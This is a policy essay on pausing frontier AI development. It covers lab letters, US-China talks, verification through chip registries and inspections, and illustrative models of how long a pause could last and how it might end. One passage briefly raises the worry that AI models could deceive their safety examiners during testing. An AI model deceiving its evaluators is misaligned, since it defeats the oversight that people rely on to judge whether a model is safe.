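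The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter did not call for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reads it as a request to prepare for future coordination and would go somewhat further himself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the appeal to a shared belief that progress may soon have to slow but that no company can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

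Asking for tools first made the letter easier to support, since people who disagreed about a pause could still agree to prepare for one. It also left open whether anyone would use the tools once they existed.

The United States and China have since started to talk about AI. Before their leaders met in September, the Center for American Progress argued that the two countries could help create the time needed to keep AI under control. At the meeting, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements, which differ even in what they call the technology. The American version uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese version uses "AI".

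On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, and officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

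BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety. That report is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech at the same summit rejecting any "globalist" regulation of AI.

These steps are useful but small. The incident channel could let each government warn the other about a dangerous system, but not check whether the other was hiding one. Shared testing methods might help them agree on which models are dangerous. Neither step gives inspectors access to data centers or creates a joint chip registry, which governments would need to verify even a one-year pause.

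### Can governments practice without a pause?

Governments could build much of this while AI development continues. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification methods on chips that American companies sell abroad. For example, exporters could ask buyers at short notice to send back particular chips, and a buyer that had smuggled them elsewhere would struggle to comply. The same methods could later help verify an international agreement.

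One precedent comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site in 1988, although both countries were still testing. The measurements helped them agree on how to verify a 1974 limit on underground tests, and the limit took effect in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) says there is a role for technical cooperation on AI safety too, but warns that working with a rival has its own risks.

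Practice of this kind is cheaper than a pause and needs far less political support. But companies may resist intrusive inspections until the law requires them. Inspectors also need experience confirming that nobody is training a frontier model. They can get some by sealing off a few data centers, but only a real pause would test whether they could confirm this across a whole country, with companies eager to restart.

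### When the first pause expires

A short pause ends by default. Opponents of an extension only have to delay a decision until the pause expires, and companies can plan their next training runs around the end date. Governments could instead agree that the pause continues until the registry and inspections are working. Companies would then have more reason to cooperate with inspectors, as long as another country's failures could not prolong the pause for them. But some governments might agree to a one-year pause only because it has a fixed end, and refuse one that could continue indefinitely.

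A short pause may also use up the political will that a long one needs. If a disaster prompted the short pause, public concern could be well past its peak by the first renewal. If the temporary alarm faded at the rate measured online after Fukushima, slightly less than half of it would remain after a year. Carlsmith also warns that poorly executed restraint could provoke a backlash, and companies that had lost a year's progress to a chaotic inspection program would probably join it.

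Governments could use the first wave of support for a pause to create institutions that outlast it. Downs observed that agencies created during a period of public alarm usually survive when attention moves on. An inspection agency and a chip registry could keep operating even if governments let the pause expire, and a later pause could then rely on them. A failed renewal need not be final, since the 1963 nuclear test ban came two years after the testing moratorium collapsed.

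The restart itself could weaken the case for another pause. If developers resumed training and nothing terrible happened, many people would conclude that the pause had been unnecessary. They might be right, but dangerous systems might be one or two generations away, in which case a few quiet months would be weak evidence about the risk.

Governments could state beforehand what the first pause is supposed to achieve. If the aim is to locate 95 percent of AI chips and catch a team that stages a secret training run as a test, people can judge the result without waiting for a disaster. A failed test would be a reason to improve the inspections, though opponents could use it to argue that a longer pause would never work.

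## How alignment beliefs and political odds decide which pause to demand

Among people who want to pause AI development, the length of pause they ask for depends on how much extra time they think alignment needs and how long they think a pause would last. The calculations below combine these two beliefs for the one-year and ten-year pauses compared earlier, with collapse hazards of 0.05 and 0.30 a year. All the inputs, including the hazards, are illustrative, and the calculations ignore leakage and catch-up surges.

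### The chance that a pause lasts long enough

| Extra time alignment needs | One-year pause lasts long enough | Ten-year pause lasts long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Half a year | 98% | 86% |
| One year | 95% | 74% |
| Three years | 0 | 41% |
| Ten years | 0 | 5% |

Anyone sure that a year is enough should prefer the short pause, but most people are unsure. Suppose alignment needs either one extra year or three. If it needs one, the short pause is 21 percentage points more likely to last long enough. If it needs three, the long pause is 41 points more likely to. Choosing the short pause therefore risks losing about twice as much as it could gain, so it is the better choice only if one year is about twice as likely as three, which means a probability above 66 percent.

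That threshold assumes governments would adopt either pause equally readily. Suppose instead they have a 30 percent chance of adopting the short pause and a 10 percent chance of adopting the long one. If alignment needs one year, requesting the short pause has a 29 percent chance of providing enough time, compared with 7 percent for the long pause. If alignment needs three years, the short pause never provides enough time, and requesting the long one has only a 4 percent chance of doing so. The threshold for requesting the short pause then falls to about a 16 percent chance that alignment needs only one year. Someone who thinks alignment will probably need three years could therefore still have good reason to request the one-year pause.

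Under this test, a pause that falls just short earns no credit. Suppose instead that each pause earned credit for the share of the required time it covered. With equal odds of adoption, the threshold would rise to 75 percent, because a long pause that collapsed after two years would earn partial credit. But if the short pause were three times as likely to be adopted, it would score higher even if alignment were certain to need three years.

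### Four combinations of beliefs

Most of the positions in this debate fit roughly into a table of four combinations:

| | Alignment needs a year or two | Alignment needs many years |
|---|---|---|
| A long pause would last | Pause until regulators are ready, or license AI without a pause | Long international halt |
| A long pause would soon break down | Short slowdown, or none | Managed slowdown, or an early pause while governments negotiate |

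The top left includes the "regulatory pause" that David Manheim proposed in the 2023 debate. Development would stop only until governments had set up an agency to vet frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Astral Codex Ten points out that this might last longer than a total stop, since many industries stay heavily regulated indefinitely. But the agency would have to be able to recognize an unsafe model. Someone who expects models to deceive their examiners, or to be dangerous even during testing, has reason to want a total stop. Matthew Barnett also thinks restrictions could last, but he sees that as a danger and is more open to licensing.

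Scher and colleagues belong in the top right with PauseAI. They think a halt could last long enough to be worth setting up, though they are not certain it would last.

Amodei fits best in the bottom left. thezvi describes his optimism about alignment as relying on operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution. Amodei is also doubtful about the politics. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that, of several forms of international cooperation, he ranks bans on clearly dangerous uses as the easiest and a broader slowdown or temporary halt as the hardest. He considers a slowdown or halt unlikely in the near future because it would be hard to verify and some country might cheat. Nora Belrose is also optimistic about alignment and doubtful that a pause would work, but she would not pause at all.

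The AI Futures Project belongs in the bottom right. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or a shutdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would let American development resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Carlsmith also belongs here, though he is less sure than Lifland that alignment needs many years.

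People in the bottom right gain little from announcing a longer pause. If alignment needs ten years, the ten-year pause has a 5 percent chance of lasting long enough, and a twenty-year pause with the same hazard would do no better. Halving the hazard would raise the chance to 22 percent. This helps explain why they work so hard on inspections and on giving governments reasons to stay in an agreement.

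After the 2023 debate, Manheim concluded that the vast majority of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. He found this encouraging, since evidence should gradually bring people into agreement. Agreement is more likely on alignment than on durability, because each new model provides some evidence about alignment, while there will be little direct evidence about durability until governments try a pause.

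### Why people who agree about alignment can want different pauses

Two people can agree that alignment is equally likely to need one extra year or three, yet demand different pauses. The first accepts the hazard of 0.30 for the ten-year pause. This gives the ten-year pause a 57 percent chance of lasting long enough, compared with 48 percent for the one-year pause, so she asks for ten years. The second expects more political trouble and puts the ten-year pause's hazard at 0.60. This lowers its chance to 36 percent, so he asks for one year. The two pauses have equal chances when the ten-year pause's hazard is about 0.41.

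The next table shows how sure someone must be that alignment needs one year, not three, before the short pause becomes the better choice:

| Hazard of the ten-year pause | Both equally likely to be adopted | Short pause twice as likely | Short pause three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07, about even odds of lasting ten years | 98% | 46% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 66% | 26% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 29% | 11% | 7% |

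The first row uses the AI Futures Project's estimate for an international slowdown. At those odds, if both pauses were equally likely to be adopted, almost nobody should prefer the short one. But if governments were twice as likely to accept the short pause as the long one, someone with no idea whether alignment needed one year or three should slightly prefer the short pause.

People who agree about alignment and politics can still disagree about the risks of waiting. In Astral Codex Ten in 2023, Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. He thought a world that never built advanced AI had a more than 50 percent chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. He therefore favored short, carefully designed pauses. Someone who shared his view of alignment but was less gloomy about a future without AI might accept a much longer pause.

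People can make modest demands even when they are seriously concerned about AI. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* is by someone who works on safety measures that AI companies could adopt on a small budget, but who does not necessarily disagree with people who campaign for costly restrictions.

### Whether a large demand helps a smaller one

Campaigners may not get the pause they ask for. PauseAI expects its lobbying to have "vaguely directional effects, rather than precise effects". A campaign for an indefinite halt might therefore produce a one-year pause, so it matters whether demanding the halt makes the shorter pause more or less likely.

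Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants first read about an activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same.

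In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. It either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at cars. Its radical tactics raised average support for a separate, moderate group from 69 to 73 points. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, but they reduced support for the group that held them. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.5 when it wanted to improve conditions on farms and 2.5 when it wanted people to stop eating animals altogether.

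A long AI halt is a radical aim, and most of its supporters use peaceful tactics. On this evidence, calling for one would neither help nor discredit a short pause, but the people making the call would win less support. Radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them, so adopting them would not solve this problem.

These results may not hold in a real campaign. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues say probably made the moderates look better by contrast. In real politics, opponents can present every group as part of the same extreme movement. Survey experiments on American policy have also found that an extreme proposal can make a milder one look more centrist, so aims may sometimes matter.

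*They're going too far*, a preprint, reports an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults in which radical climate activists increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. If the same is true of AI, keeping that distance might be easy for Amodei, who openly opposes a halt, but it would be awkward for Lifland, who wants an early pause to lead to a long international deal.

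According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, neither Amodei nor Sam Altman signed the 2023 letter, and people who warned of extinction came to be mocked as "doomers". Three years later, both men called for a slower pace. Earlier campaigners may have made the idea of slowing down more respectable, but Amodei gives other reasons for changing his mind.

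Moderate demands can fail too. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* responds to people who call a pause a "radical pipe dream" by pointing to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed even though its requirements for the largest AI models were fairly light. Alberto reports that President Trump also rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A heavily qualified demand may not inspire many people either. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that asking companies to pause only if everyone else does can attract only limited support.

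### What bargaining research suggests

The first number mentioned in a negotiation can act as an anchor that pulls the final agreement toward it. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, by Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, combined 374 results from 90 studies. Ambitious first offers won terms 1.14 standard deviations better than moderate ones did, but they also led to fewer agreements and left the other side less satisfied, each by about 0.4 standard deviations. All these effects shrank as negotiations grew more complex, so an anchor would probably have less influence on talks that cover inspections, chips and research as well as the length of a pause.

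The risk of no agreement is also less certain than the better terms, since only 13 of the 374 results measured that risk. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations* cites Harvard professor Max Bazerman's warning that people in experiments may be keener to reach a deal than real negotiators.

Real sales suggest that opening offers should be moderately ambitious. Schweinsberg, Petrowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the first-offer conundrum*, studied more than 26 million eBay negotiations. Lower opening offers steadily reduced the final price, but the risk of no sale did not rise in a straight line. The best opening offer was 80 percent of the seller's price on average, though it ranged from 33 to 95 percent depending on the product, demand and how much the buyer minded losing the sale. A campaigner who wants a one-year pause and asks for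 ten years is far more ambitious than the average buyer should be. Failed talks about a pause would also leave AI companies racing, whereas an eBay buyer can often find another seller.

Suppose campaigners who ask for a one-year pause have a 30 percent chance of getting it. If they ask for ten years, they have a 5 percent chance of getting ten and some chance of getting one year as a compromise. Whether the larger demand is worthwhile depends partly on how likely that compromise is.

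| Belief about alignment | Chance of a one-year compromise needed |
|---|---|
| It certainly needs one year | 26% |
| It is equally likely to need one year or three | 24% |
| It certainly needs three years | None |

Someone in the middle row can accept a fall in the overall chance of a pause only from 30 to 29 percent, so the larger demand is a poor choice for that person if it alienates even a few potential supporters. Someone sure that alignment needs three years loses nothing by asking for ten years, because on the strict test a one-year pause would be useless.

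The compromise might also be one that PauseAI fears could be worse than no pause. The group's remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants, which makes it harder to bluff by asking for ten years.

### Fixed, renewable and conditional endings

Anyone demanding a pause also has to specify how it would end. A fixed term ends on a set date, and a renewable term ends unless governments extend it. A conditional pause continues until developers meet a safety standard.

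To compare only how the pauses end, suppose every version has the same collapse hazard, 0.30 a year, and alignment is again equally likely to need one extra year or three. Suppose also that governments try to renew the pause while alignment needs more time and succeed 69 percent of the time, and that whoever judges the safety standard makes no mistakes.

| How the pause ends | Chance that it lasts long enough | Average time paused after alignment has had enough |
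|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of one year | 37% | None |
| One-year term, renewable | 47% | None |
| Safety condition | 57% | None |
| Fixed term of ten years | 57% | 1.7 years |

The conditional pause does best here because it adjusts to how hard alignment turns out to be. The renewable pause would do equally well if governments were about 23 percent more likely to adopt it. They might be that much more likely, since it wouldn't commit them to a halt of unknown length.

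*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a trade-off between predictable delay and predictable safety. If a pause has a fixed end date, companies and voters know roughly what they will give up, but how safe AI is at the end depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If the pause lasts until AI meets a safety condition, they know roughly how safe AI will be when it ends, but not how long they will have to wait.

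A safety condition is also harder to check. Inspectors enforcing a fixed pause have to confirm that nobody is using computing power to train or improve models. Enforcing a safety condition requires someone to assess danger, which nobody can measure directly. If alignment needed three years and the judges in the example wrongly ended the pause after one year in half of those cases, the conditional pause would have a 47 percent chance of lasting long enough, no better than the renewable one.

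The judges also need to be independent, because a government eager to restart could declare that an international condition had been met, much as Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic can with its own training delay. Belrose expects arguments over lifting a pause to turn into a culture war that has little to do with the state of safety research. That could keep a pause in force long after it had served its purpose. Renewable terms would be vulnerable too, since each vote would reopen the argument.

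Conditions can also go out of date. Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level of capability, or a training limit of about 10^25 FLOP, would be basically unworkable today. PauseAI's proposal uses both thresholds. A condition based on evidence of safety should stay relevant longer than one based on a particular model or amount of compute, but it gives more discretion to whoever judges the evidence. Regular reviews could help, provided the pause continued by default while governments updated the technical limits.

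Adding a final date to a pause that depends on a safety condition would reassure people who fear a permanent ban. But if alignment research goes badly, the date will arrive before anyone has met the condition, and governments will have to either end the pause anyway or extend it past the date. The agreement would need to specify in advance which they will do.
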